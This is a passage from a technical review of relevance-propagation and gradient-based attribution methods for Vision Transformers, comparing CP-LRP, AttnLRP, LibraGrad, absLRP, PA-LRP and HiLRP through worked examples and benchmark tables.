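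| Finer-CAM | 85.06 | 0.37 |
| Transformer Attribution | 377.67 | 0.29 |
| AttnLRP | 67.16 | 0.29 |

The ratio of 14.45 compares GradSkip with MUTEX, the runner-up, whose four authors all co-wrote GradSkip. MUTEX and TIS need a lot of computation because they run the network on many masked versions of the image. AttnLRP and two other LRP methods need slightly less computation than GradSkip. GradSkip therefore saves computation compared with masking methods, but not compared with other methods that need only one backward pass.

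The lead also depends on two settings, the 25% threshold and the equal mix of the two head scores. Without the threshold, the score in the table falls from 0.45 to 0.37. With only one of the head scores, it falls to 0.33 or 0.35. Buratti and colleagues chose both settings on the ImageNet validation set, using the same measures as in the main comparison, and the 5,000 test images came from that set too. This probably inflates GradSkip's ImageNet results, although the results on blood cells suggest that the settings also work on other images. The researchers say they tuned the competing methods as well.

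### LibraGrad: repairing the gradient

All of these methods rely on gradients, and ordinary gradients in a transformer are a poor guide to contributions. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, trace the problem to a property they call FullGrad-completeness. A network has it if multiplying every input and every bias by its gradient, and adding the results, gives back the output:

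f(x) = (∂f/∂x) · x + Σ (∂f/∂b) · b

ReLU networks satisfy this because near any input they are linear apart from a constant. Transformers violate it because, as with the basic LRP rule, a product of two varying quantities counts its output twice, and LayerNorm passes on almost nothing.

LibraGrad leaves the network's output unchanged and edits only the backward pass:

- In attention, the gradient flows through the values, and the attention weights count as constants.
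- In LayerNorm, the standard deviation counts as a constant.
- In GELU, which computes xΦ(x), the factor Φ(x) counts as a constant.

The last edit fixes the sign error that ordinary gradients make at a GELU input of −1. With Φ(−1) held constant at 0.16, gradient times input is −0.16, which equals the GELU's output.

GradSkip claims to promote the same property by rescaling each block's gradients to a common size. This multiplies all of a block's gradients by the same number, so it can't restore the balance between the branches inside the block. It also doesn't affect the map, because every later formula in GradSkip divides one quantity from a block by another from the same block, and the number cancels.

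Mehri and colleagues applied their correction to existing methods on ViT-Base. They masked parts of 1,000 ImageNet images, starting with the most relevant, and measured the damage to the predictions, so a higher score is better. Masking in random order scored 26.5.

| Method | Ordinary gradients | LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 34.4 | 38.6 |
| Grad-CAM, added over layers | 45.6 | 61.4 |
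| TokenTM | 56.8 | 59.1 |
| GAE | 58.2 | 61.6 |
| AttCAT | 46.9 | 63.5 |
| FullGrad+ | 44.2 | 63.1 |

FullGrad+ multiplies the tokens entering each layer, and every bias, by their gradients and sums the products. It makes no special use of attention weights, yet with corrected gradients it beats GAE. Mehri and colleagues conclude that methods combining attention with gradients are unnecessary once the gradients are correct. The table supports this for FullGrad+, though AttCAT, which uses attention, scores about the same.

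The same test, run by a different team from Wu and colleagues, also included TokenTM. TokenTM scored below GAE on ImageNet and the three other datasets, with and without the correction, so the small advantage that Wu and colleagues reported may not carry over to other set-ups.

Mehri and colleagues call the improvement universal, but their tests on ViT-Base had one exception: input × gradient fell from 25.5 to 21.6 on bone X-rays. GAE gained relatively little everywhere, possibly because it uses gradients at the attention weights and never multiplies them by token values far back in the network, where the distortions have built up over more layers.

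LibraGrad still uses relevance rules in effect. It holds attention weights and normalisation factors constant, as CP-LRP does, and input × gradient on the edited network is a form of LRP. These edits also account for only part of the result. Correcting the gradients raises input × gradient from 34.4 to 38.6, adding layers and biases without the correction gives 44.2, and combining the two gives 63.1. But FullGrad+ counts the score again at every layer, so its values no longer add up to the class score, and a patch's value is not its share of that score.

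## Which rules carry relevance through softmax, matrix products and normalisation?

Two years before LibraGrad, *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022; a different team from FocusViT's) treated attention weights and normalisation factors as constants in the backward pass. This method, called CP-LRP or conservative propagation, passes relevance through attention only via the values. AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) also sends relevance through the softmax to the queries and keys. On Vision Transformers, the choice between the two methods mattered much less than whether the linear layers used the gamma rule.

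### CP-LRP: relevance follows the values

Ali and colleagues started from gradient times input and looked for the steps where it gains or loses relevance. They found that in an attention head, the inputs' total relevance differs from the output's by a term proportional to the covariance between the attention scores and the tokens. An attention score measures how well a query matches a key, before the softmax is applied.

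The three-token example illustrates this term. Its attention weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 can come from attention scores of 0, 0.916 and 0.405, whose exponentials are 1, 2.5 and 1.5. Patch 1 has the highest attention score but the lowest value for "dog", so the covariance is negative, about −0.28. Attention adds 0.8 to the dog score, but gradient times input counts the covariance twice, once for the queries and once for the keys, so it would pass back only 0.8 − 0.56 = 0.24.

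CP-LRP removes the term by treating the attention weights as constants. O = AV is then linear in the values, so for "dog" the basic LRP rule gives the familiar products of weight and value: −0.2 for patch 1, 0.9 for patch 2 and, with the residual connection, 0.3 for CLS. Researchers had already treated the multiplicative gates of LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, as constants.

The LayerNorm rule also treats a term as constant, in this case the standard deviation. Suppose a token has two entries, 3 and 1. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1, so LayerNorm returns 1 and −1. Let the class score be the first output. Ordinary gradients give both entries almost no relevance, because practically any token whose first entry exceeds its second produces the same output. If we fix the standard deviation at 1, the first output is half the difference between the entries. Their relevances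 are then 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to the class score of 1.

Ali and colleagues tested each change separately on nine datasets. They began with an empty input, added elements from most to least relevant, and scored each change by how quickly the probability of the correct class rose, so higher scores are better.

| Data | GAE | Gradient × input | Attention constant | LayerNorm constant | Both |
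|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.821 | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.872 | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
| Molecules | 0.675 | 0.646 | 0.645 | 0.702 | 0.707 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.426 | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.948 |

On all nine datasets, most of the improvement came from the LayerNorm change. Holding the attention weights fixed, without the LayerNorm change, slightly lowered two of the scores shown here. The experiments therefore support the LayerNorm rule much better than the attention rule. None of them used a standard Vision Transformer. The digits were cut into irregular segments and classified by a graph transformer, where GAE did only slightly better than a random order (0.324).

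### Competition for attention

CP-LRP gives patch 1 a relevance of −0.2, although we saw earlier that removing the patch raises the dog score by 1.2. Losing the patch's own negative contribution accounts for 0.2 of the rise. The other 1.0 comes from its attention weight going to the other tokens. The weight of CLS doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, which adds 0.1, and that of patch 2 doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, which adds 0.9. Patch 1 lowered the dog score mainly by taking attention away from patch 2.

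The earlier formula for removing a token shows the gap more clearly if we write it with m, the attention-weighted average value of the other tokens. Removing a token with weight a and value v then lowers the score by

av − am

CP-LRP keeps only the first term. For patch 1, m is 2.0, so the omitted term is 1.0. For patch 2, m is only about −0.14, so CP-LRP's 0.9 is close to the actual fall of 0.94. The error is largest for a token that draws a lot of attention away from strong evidence. If patch 1's value for "dog" were 0, CP-LRP would give it no relevance, yet removing it would still raise the score by 1.0.

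Whether this is an error depends on the question. With the attention weights held at their actual values, patch 1 added exactly −0.2 to the score, but someone deciding whether to cover the patch needs the other number. CP-LRP also can't explain why CLS attended to patch 1, because it always assigns zero relevance to queries and keys.

### AttnLRP: half for each factor, and a rule for the softmax

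When two quantities that depend on the image are multiplied, AttnLRP gives half the relevance to each. Achtibat and colleagues derive this rule in two ways. The first is a Taylor expansion of the product av, which assigns av to each factor and leaves a constant of −av. Sharing that constant equally leaves each factor with av/2. The second uses Shapley values from game theory, which average what each factor contributes over every possible order of adding them. If both factors start at zero, the first one added contributes nothing and the second contributes the whole product, so each contributes half on average.

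The Shapley argument compares each weight with zero and leaves the other weights alone. In a softmax, the other weights would have to grow. Competition for attention can therefore enter AttnLRP only at the softmax, where the rule is

R(xᵢ) = xᵢ (Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ)

Here xᵢ is an attention score, sᵢ the resulting weight and Rᵢ the relevance of that weight. The subtracted term accounts for the weight that other tokens lose when one attention score rises.

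For "dog", half of the attention output's relevance of 0.8 goes to the weights, which get 0.05, −0.1 and 0.45, as in Transformer Attribution. The softmax rule then gives

CLS: 0 × (0.05 − 0.2 × 0.4) = 0

Patch 1: 0.916 × (−0.1 − 0.5 × 0.4) = −0.275

Patch 2: 0.405 × (0.45 − 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.134

The softmax receives a relevance of 0.4 and passes on −0.141. The difference, 0.541, goes to the constant term of the Taylor expansion. Achtibat and colleagues treat this term as a hidden bias and count its relevance as preserved, but none of it appears on the heatmap.

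The relevance of each attention score then splits equally between the query, which belongs to CLS, and the key, which belongs to the token that CLS attends to. If the query and key maps have no biases, the final amounts are:

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | CLS | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | −0.20 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| AttnLRP | −0.24 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Fall in score if removed | −1.20 | 0.94 | – | – |

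AttnLRP captures some of the competition. Ignoring signs, patch 1's relevance is 46% as large as patch 2's under AttnLRP, compared with 22% under CP-LRP. Based on the effects of removal, it would be 127%. AttnLRP falls short partly because its rule in effect compares each attention score with a score of zero, which doesn't remove a token. In the example, CLS has a score of exactly 0 and still receives a fifth of the attention.

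As in the earlier two-token example, adding the same constant to every attention score changes the relevances but not the attention weights. Adding 1 to all three scores changes the relevances leaving the softmax to −0.03, −0.575 and 0.464. Subtracting 0.916 instead gives patch 1 a relevance of zero and patch 2 a relevance of −0.169. The total is −0.141 in every case, so the constant only moves relevance between tokens.

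Whether the offset affects the heatmap depends on where it comes from. A bias in the key map adds the same amount to every attention score in a row. The epsilon rule assigns the extra relevance to the bias, so the tokens' shares don't change. But a component common to all the tokens can produce the same offset, and then the extra relevance goes to the tokens. An offset of 1 would change patch 1's relevance by −0.15 and patch 2's by +0.165, even though the shared component doesn't affect which patch gets more attention.

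Very sharp attention loses relevance in a different way. If CLS attends only to one token, small changes in the scores hardly change the softmax output, and the rule passes no relevance back through the softmax. The value path still carries its half, so the head returns about half of the relevance it received.

At LayerNorm, AttnLRP passes relevance through the division unchanged, which has the same effect as CP-LRP's rule of treating the divisor as a constant. Achtibat and colleagues present a Taylor expansion around zero as the derivation of what had been a heuristic. But the expansion is a poor approximation. With LayerNorm's usual ε of 10⁻⁶, its slope at zero is 1,000, so for an input of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 it gives an output of 1,000 instead of 1. The derivation works because it also assigns the leftover −999 to the only available input. This is reasonable, but it restates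 CP-LRP's choice in more formal terms.

GELU also passes relevance back unchanged. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives the same rule for functions applied to each entry separately. The original CP-LRP recipe uses the ordinary gradient for GELU, so it keeps the sign error at negative inputs.

### Relevance rules as edits to backpropagation

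A programmer can implement these rules with ordinary backpropagation, because libraries such as PyTorch allow variables to be detached. The network uses a detached variable's value as usual, but backpropagation treats it as a constant. Ali and colleagues detach the attention weights and LayerNorm's denominator, then compute gradient times input. In the example, the gradient of the dog score with respect to patch 1's value is the patch's attention weight, 0.5. Multiplying this by the value, −0.4, gives the relevance of −0.2. Because backpropagation has less to compute, the method runs at least as fast as ordinary gradient times input.

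The other rules work the same way. In the table below, square brackets mark the detached part, and every expression gives the same output as the original step.

| Step | Expression | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, CP-LRP | [A]V | All relevance goes to the values |
| Matrix product, AttnLRP | ½AV + ½[AV] | Half goes to each factor |
| LayerNorm | (x − μ) / [√(σ² + ε)] | The denominator gets none |
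| GELU | x[Φ(x)] | Relevance passes unchanged |
| Linear layer, gamma rule | (s + γp)[s / (s + γp)] | Supporting inputs count more |

In the last row, s is a neuron's sum and p is the sum of its positive contributions. The expression applies when s is positive. The gamma rule is slower than the other edits because it requires computing p.

AttnLRP's rule for the softmax is the same as gradient times input, so the gradient computation there needs no change. Inside attention, AttnLRP therefore differs from ordinary gradients only by halving them at each matrix product. CP-LRP passes no relevance through the softmax.

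### Why Vision Transformer gradients are noisy

Both methods still gave noisy maps on Vision Transformers when they used the epsilon rule in the linear layers. A patch influences the class score along a huge number of routes through the network. The gradient along each route is the product of its weights and slopes, and it can be positive or negative. When large positive and negative terms nearly cancel, the total gradient is a small remainder. In what researchers call gradient shattering, a slight change to the image alters the slopes a little in all twelve blocks, which can change the size or even the sign of this remainder while the class score barely changes.

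Achtibat and colleagues suggest that language models escape most of this noise because text consists of discrete units, but they did not test this.

The gamma rule reduces noise by limiting how much opposing relevances can grow. For a neuron with contributions of 10 and −9 and a relevance of 1, the epsilon rule assigns the inputs relevances of 10 and −9, whose absolute values add up to 19. The gamma rule assigns 7 and −6 with γ = 0.05, for a total of 13, and about 3.6 and −2.6 with γ = 0.25, for a total of about 6.1. Two such neurons in a row could multiply the magnitude by 361 under the epsilon rule and by 169 with γ = 0.05, so a small γ makes a large difference over many layers. When a neuron's sum is negative, the rule gives extra weight to the negative contributions instead of the positive ones.

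Achtibat and colleagues tried the epsilon, z-plus, gamma and alpha-beta rules on different types of layer and kept the combination that did best in masking tests. It uses the gamma rule with γ = 0.25 for the convolution that turns patches into tokens and γ = 0.05 for linear layers outside attention, and the epsilon rule for the linear maps inside attention. They warn that other models may need different values.

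They also give a z-plus version of the softmax rule, which can't amplify relevance. In the "dog" example it returns 0, −0.04 and 0.09 instead of 0, −0.275 and 0.134. It takes more computation, so where speed matters they recommend skipping the softmax, as CP-LRP does, and using AttnLRP's rules everywhere else.

### The 2024 comparison

Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods on 3,200 ImageNet images. They scored each method by the area between two curves, where a larger area is better. Both curves show the class score as pixels are removed, one from least to most relevant and the other from most to least relevant.

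| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-L/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Input × gradient | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.98 |
| Rollout | 1.31 | 1.41 | 1.90 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout (GAE) | 2.60 | 2.86 | 2.69 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.90 |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| AttnLRP, gamma rule | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |

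KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by masking different combinations of image segments. Here it used about 100 segments and 2,000 runs of the network per image. On ViT-B/16, it beat every method that didn't use the gamma rule, but both gamma versions beat it with a single backward pass.

On ViT-B/16, AttnLRP improves on the original CP-LRP by 3.66 points, of which 3.53 (96%) come from adding the gamma rule to CP-LRP. The gamma rule accounts for 91% of the improvement on ViT-L/16 and 96% on ViT-L/32. Sending relevance through the softmax adds at most 0.2 points. The table has no AttnLRP result with the epsilon rule, so it can't show whether the softmax rule would help more, or perhaps add noise, without gamma.

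The comparison favours the gamma versions in two ways. First, the team tuned them using the same kind of masking test that produced the scores, although it also tuned several competitors. Second, the test removes individual pixels, which LRP can rank within a patch, whereas rollout and GAE give only one number per patch. The ranking may also not hold elsewhere. In the later GradSkip comparison, AttnLRP did no better than Transformer Attribution on ViT-Base.

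AttnLRP's additional rules made a bigger difference in language models with more products and softmaxes. One test used Mixtral, which also uses a softmax to weight the outputs of several MLPs. AttnLRP ranked a word from the correct answer as most relevant in 96% of questions, compared with 50% for CP-LRP. Using AttnLRP's rules only in attention gave 70%, and the rest of the gain came from applying them to the MLPs and their softmax weighting. ViT-B/16 doesn't have these extra products and softmaxes, which helps explain why the two methods score so similarly on it.

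### absLRP: relevance by absolute size

Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed a rule that treats cancellation as a sign of importance. Their method, absLRP, keeps only positive contributions, as z-plus does, but divides them by the absolute value of the neuron's full sum:

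Rᵢ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼ⁺ / (|sⱼ| + ε) · Rⱼ

Vukadin and colleagues give an example in which two inputs, both equal to 1, feed two neurons. The first neuron receives contributions of 2 and −1, and the second receives −5 and 6. Each neuron therefore outputs 1, and the network outputs their sum, 2. The z-plus rule gives each input half of the relevance. Vukadin and colleagues object that the second neuron receives much larger contributions, and their rule divides the relevance 25% to 75%.

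The example also shows two drawbacks of absLRP. Before normalisation, the inputs get relevances of 2 and 6, which add up to four times the output, so absLRP doesn't divide the output score among them. It also gives the first input positive relevance, although that input's contributions add up to −3. Setting that input to zero would raise the output from 2 to 5, or to 6 if the neurons use ReLU.

In a transformer, absLRP treats LayerNorm's mean and variance and the softmax's denominator as constants. It runs a separate backward pass for each factor of a product and adds the results without halving them. To make the maps class-specific, it starts with a relevance of 1 for the chosen class and −1/N for each other class, where N is the number of classes. The printed code returns twice the relevance that the formula gives at every step. In a network with residual connections, this doubling would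 favour routes through more layers, so the formula is a better starting point for implementing absLRP.

Vukadin and colleagues tested absLRP on ViT-Base with a measure of their own and with established ones. Their measure combines stability under masking and agreement with gradients with a test of whether relevance falls on the right picture in a mosaic of four. Focus, an existing measure, uses similar mosaics. The ImageNet results were:

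| Method | Their measure (higher is better) | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Focus (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| absLRP | 0.075 | 0.457 | 0.803 | 0.826 |
| HiResCAM | 0.047 | 0.383 | 0.833 | 0.913 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.024 | 0.317 | 0.820 | 0.913 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.006 | 0.384 | 0.813 | 0.798 |
| Rollout | 0.000 | 0.414 | 0.789 | 0.496 |

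absLRP leads only on the new measure. When the most relevant pixels went first, it came seventh of eight methods, behind plain last-layer attention. It did have the most stable maps under small changes to the image. The claim of top or near-top results on most measures fits the convolutional networks in the study better than the Vision Transformer.

Much of the lead on the new measure also depends on resolution. When the researchers stopped the backward pass at the patches, the score fell from 0.075 to 0.041, below that of HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM. Sending relevance only through the values, as CP-LRP does, lowered the score from 0.075 to 0.064, and from 0.072 to 0.047 on a second dataset, PascalVOC. Queries and keys thus contributed more here than in the AttnLRP comparison, but nobody had used this measure before.

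### Rules since 2025

Recent work has mostly returned to treating attention weights as constants. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes DAVE, also from 2026, as fixing the attention weights and LayerNorm statistics the way CP-LRP does. HiLRP builds on AttnLRP but also uses the CP-LRP rule for attention. Nishankar and colleagues sort the operations of hierarchical Vision Transformers into four kinds, each with one rule: linear maps; products; normalisations and gates; and steps that only rearrange tokens. Merging four neighbouring tokens needs no rule of its own, because it concatenates their vectors and applies a linear map. When a network shifts its attention windows, relevance moves with the tokens. State-space models, which mix tokens by a different mechanism, would need a fifth rule.

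The evidence from text models is mixed. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on BERT by removing one input element at a time from film reviews. CP-LRP's relevances correlated better with the resulting changes than AttnLRP's did, but AttnLRP did better when elements were removed cumulatively. Constant weights helped most in the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's product rule could be the better choice in early ones. CP-LRP can do better even though it misses the competition for attention in the three-token example, because including that competition helps only if the approximation is good. The paper points out that a linear approximation of the softmax can miss the large shift in attention when a token is removed.

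Bakish and colleagues add the relevance of the position embeddings, which AttnLRP leaves out of its heatmap. In their comparison on Vision Transformers, maps made from the position embeddings alone performed about as well as AttnLRP's and covered more of the object. The embeddings are the same for every image, so such a map can show which places mattered for a class, but not which colours or textures the network detected there.

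## What do the rules still lose or misassign?

Achtibat and colleagues presented AttnLRP as the first method to explain a whole transformer faithfully with about as much computation as one backward pass. But its heatmap leaves out the relevance of position embeddings, its rule for products can give two different results for the same function, and it has no rules for several kinds of layer in hierarchical models. CP-LRP also leaves out the relevance of position embeddings and has no rules for those layers.

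### Relevance that ends at a position

When relevance is propagated back to the sum of a patch's token and its position embedding, part of it belongs to each. An ordinary LRP heatmap shows the token's share, propagated back to the pixels, but omits the position embedding's share.

PA-LRP (positional-aware LRP), which Bakish and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2025, keeps the positional share and adds it to the patch's value on the map. It divides the relevance with the epsilon rule. If E is one entry of the token before the addition, P the matching entry of the position embedding and R the relevance of their sum, the position receives

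R_P = P / (P + E + ε) · R

Suppose E = 0.3, P = 0.9 and R = 0.4. The position gets 0.3 and the pixels get 0.1. AttnLRP would show 0.1 for this entry and PA-LRP would show 0.4.

In DeiT, position embeddings received 16.75% of the total relevance in the Tiny version, 22.39% in Small and 9.22% in Base. Models with rotary embeddings encode position by rotating the queries and keys at every attention layer. In these models, PA-LRP assigns half the relevance of each rotated query and key to the rotation. This wouldn't work with CP-LRP, which sends no relevance to queries and keys.

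To make its final map, PA-LRP adds up only the positive relevances within each patch. If a patch has two entries with relevances of 3 and −1, the map shows 3 instead of 2. Bakish and colleagues criticise earlier methods for breaking conservation by ignoring positions, but their own map also breaks it by dropping the negative entries.

They ran masking tests on ImageNet, with maps for either the predicted or the true class:

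| DeiT version | Method | Most relevant first, predicted / true (lower is better) | Least relevant first, predicted / true (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | AttnLRP | 10.8 / 8.0 | 52.2 / 47.5 |
| Base | PA-LRP | 9.9 / 9.2 | 55.0 / 50.2 |
| Small | AttnLRP | 10.5 / 9.8 | 50.7 / 45.1 |
| Small | PA-LRP | 9.1 / 8.5 | 53.5 / 47.9 |
| Tiny | AttnLRP | 2.8 / 2.5 | 43.8 / 37.5 |
| Tiny | PA-LRP | 3.6 / 3.2 | 50.1 / 42.6 |

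PA-LRP beat AttnLRP by 2.7 to 6.3 points in all six comparisons when the least relevant pixels were removed first. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, it won three comparisons and lost three, and no gap was larger than 1.4 points. PA-LRP seems to be better than AttnLRP at identifying patches the model doesn't need, but no better at finding the ones it depends on most. This is consistent with its maps, which cover more of the object.

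It is hard to say how much of PA-LRP's gain comes from position. PA-LRP both adds the positional share to AttnLRP's map and discards negative entries, and the vision tests don't measure the effects of these changes separately. An ablation on the language model Llama 2 suggests that how relevance is added up matters a great deal. When Bakish and colleagues stopped collecting each layer's positive relevance separately, one of their scores fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779.

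A masking test also can't check the positional share directly, because painting over a patch changes its pixels but leaves its position embedding in place. In the example above, masking could remove the 0.1 but not the 0.3. A better masking score therefore suggests that positional relevance helps locate important patches, but it doesn't show that the network's use of position contributed 0.3.

The evidence for maps made from position alone is weaker still for images, consisting of example maps such as those of a snake, a bird and a shark. Bakish and colleagues report masking scores for the position-only variant only on language models. On Llama 2, it scored 0.771, close to AttnLRP's 0.779. On multiple-choice questions with Llama 3, it scored 0.374, against AttnLRP's 0.365. Both models use rotary embeddings in every layer, so the scores may not carry over to DeiT, which adds position information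 only once.

Whether positional relevance belongs on a heatmap depends on what the map should explain. Bakish and colleagues construct a small attention layer whose query, key and value weights are all zero, so its output depends only on position. LRP gives every token a relevance of zero, which they call unfaithful. But changing the tokens would not change the output, so zero correctly describes their effect and is wrong only if the map should also account for position. PA-LRP adds the relevance of content and position together, so someone who wants to know whether a classifier reacts to what a patch contains or to where it lies would need two separate maps.

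### One function, two maps

In 2017, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function should get the same explanation, even if they are implemented differently. They showed that LRP lacks this property in networks with ReLU, and You et al. proved in 2025 that AttnLRP's rule for products also lacks it.

AttnLRP's relevance scores can depend on the order in which a network multiplies its inputs, even though the output is the same. For example, a network can compute y = x₁x₂x₃ by multiplying either the first two inputs first or the last two first. If the inputs are 2, 3 and 4, the output is 24. AttnLRP splits relevance equally between the two factors of each product, so the input multiplied last gets 12 and the other two get 6 each.

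| Order of multiplication | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24 in both networks, so nothing about the function justifies either ranking. This weakens one of AttnLRP's justifications for the equal split, which is that it agrees with Shapley values for two factors that start from zero. For three factors, the Shapley values would be 8 each in any order, but applying the two-factor rule twice doesn't produce them.

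ViT-B/16 applies a softmax to the product of queries and keys before multiplying by the values, so a programmer can't regroup the two products. The proof therefore doesn't show that AttnLRP's maps of ViT-B/16 are ambiguous. The problem is more serious for linear attention, which omits the softmax and makes (QKᵀ)V equal to Q(KᵀV). The second order takes less computation because it avoids the large matrix of token pairs, so a change made only for speed could alter the heatmap. CP-LRP avoids this problem as long as the values always carry the relevance. In the example, if x₃ is the value, it gets all 24 in both orders.

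You et al. confirmed that AttnLRP can produce different maps for networks that compute the same function. They compared two small digit classifiers that had the same weights but performed their multiplications in different orders, and the two sets of maps had a correlation of only 0.79. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual image, gave identical maps for both networks because it depends only on the function.

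Identical maps can still be wrong. The test was leave-one-out, which removes each input in turn and records how much the class score falls. Integrated gradients had a correlation of −0.37 with these changes, and AttnLRP had 0.07 for one network and −0.07 for the other. The exact figures deserve some caution because You and colleagues rescaled every map to add up to 1 before comparing. If a map's values add up to a negative number, rescaling reverses their signs, which also reverses the sign of the correlation.

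Their results on the language model BERT differ between the two sets of film reviews. On the short texts of SST, skipping the softmax, as CP-LRP does, raised the correlation with leave-one-out from AttnLRP's 0.22 to 0.52. On the longer reviews of IMDB, the correlation barely rose, from 0.25 to 0.26. When words were removed cumulatively, AttnLRP did better on SST (0.83 against 0.79), but CP-LRP did better on IMDB (6.75 against 6.36).

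They also skipped the softmax in only some layers and kept AttnLRP's rule in the others. On SST, skipping it in the last six layers gave a correlation of 0.55, slightly higher than skipping it in all twelve, while skipping it in the first six gave only 0.29. On IMDB, by contrast, skipping it in only the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, and skipping it in the first seven to nine gave the best results, about 0.30.

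This report covers no test of the leave-one-out result on a Vision Transformer, where the result could be quite different. Neighbouring patches often show nearly the same thing, and leave-one-out underrates redundant patches. If either of two patches is enough to identify a dog, removing one hardly changes the score, so both appear unimportant even though the network uses them.

### Windows, merged patches and linear attention

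The rules so far assume that every block has the same tokens, that any token can attend to any other, and that a softmax sets the weights. Hierarchical models drop one or more of these assumptions. Swin restricts attention to small windows and shifts them between blocks. Between stages, it merges each 2 × 2 group of tokens into one. The Pyramid Vision Transformer (PVT) shrinks the grid of keys and values before attention, MaxViT alternates between local and global attention, and EfficientViT uses linear attention.

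A program that applies AttnLRP to a shifted-window transformer uses ordinary gradients wherever it has no relevance rule. This is harmless at a window shift, but at a normalisation layer it loses nearly all of the total relevance.

Linear attention shows why correcting one step at a time can also go wrong. For one query, its output is

φ(q) · Σ φ(k)vᵀ / (φ(q) · Σ φ(k))

where the sums run over the tokens and φ is a simple function such as ReLU. Gradient times input counts the numerator three times, once each for the query, keys and values. It subtracts the denominator twice, once for the query and once for the keys, and so ends up with the right total. If a programmer treats only the denominator as a constant, as in LayerNorm, the total triples.

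HiLRP, which Nishankar and colleagues described in a preprint of September 2026, avoids writing new rules for each architecture by using one rule for each of its four types of operation:

| Operation | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Query, key and value maps; convolutions; patch merging | Gamma rule |
| Product of two varying quantities | Queries and keys; attention weights and values | One factor counts as a constant |
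| Normalisation or gate | LayerNorm, softmax, the denominator in linear attention | The divisor or gate counts as a constant |
| Reindexing | Splitting heads, forming and shifting windows | Relevance moves with the token |

If every step conserves relevance, any chain of those steps does too, so supporting a new network mostly means sorting its layers into the four types.

In patch merging, for example, suppose the four tokens contribute 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1 to one entry of the merged token, and that entry has a relevance of 1. If each weight has the same sign as its contribution, HiLRP's default of γ = 0.25 gives the tokens shares of 0.59, 0.29, 0.20 and −0.08. Merging places the tokens' vectors end to end, so each share can return to the token it came from. PVT computes its smaller grid of keys and values with a convolution, which is also a linear map, but its neighbourhoods can overlap.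 Where they do, a token collects shares from every neighbourhood it belongs to.

Nishankar and colleagues tested whether explanation maps for Swin move with the image by shifting pictures by whole windows and comparing the maps before and after. The rank correlation was about 0.90 for HiLRP and between 0.41 and 0.61 for a gradient map. The correlation couldn't be expected to reach 1, because Swin's activations also change a little under such a shift.

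The four rules do not cover MobileViT-v2, which normalises over the whole feature map, so every location depends on the entire image. Treating the mean as a constant made localisation worse and did not improve conservation. Nishankar and colleagues left this network out of their conservation results and consider the right rule an open question.

### How much relevance reaches the pixels?

HiLRP follows CP-LRP in attention because of an ablation on 200 images, in which AttnLRP's softmax rule kept 0.29 of the relevance and CP-LRP kept 0.82. The network used for these figures is not named in the main text, but they agree with the three-token example, where AttnLRP passed back 0.46 of the dog score and CP-LRP passed back all of it. Nishankar and colleagues call AttnLRP's result a heuristic rather than a decomposition of the score. Achtibat and colleagues would attribute the missing part to a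 hidden bias. In the same ablation, however, the softmax rule localised objects better on ViT-B, even though its conservation error was more than twice as large.

Nishankar and colleagues then measured the total relevance at the pixels on 100 images and divided it by the class score, so a value of 1 would mean exact conservation. The naive version is AttnLRP without added rules for hierarchical layers.

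| Network | Naive AttnLRP | HiLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.16 |

The naive version loses all the relevance on four of the five networks and triples it on the fifth, Swin. This is good evidence that a method needs a rule for every layer, but it doesn't show that HiLRP's attention rule is better than AttnLRP's, because a fair comparison would give AttnLRP the same corrections at the normalisation layers.

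HiLRP's totals are also well short of 1. Nishankar and colleagues define conservation as pixel relevances adding up exactly to the class score, and claim that only HiLRP preserves it across these architectures. By that definition, HiLRP doesn't conserve relevance on any of the five, since between 23% and 87% of the score fails to reach the pixels. If keeping only 0.29 of the score makes AttnLRP a heuristic, HiLRP's totals of 0.13 and 0.16 are hard to call a decomposition, although the two sets of figures may not come from the same network.

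The paper acknowledges the shortfall in its limitations. It guarantees conservation only at the level of tokens, where a high-precision reference implementation conserved relevance to within 10⁻¹¹, and calls conservation at the pixels approximate. It gives the range of pixel totals as one sixth to four fifths, but the lowest measured total is closer to one eighth. It also describes the remaining problem on EfficientViT-B2 as inflation, although the table shows a shortfall.

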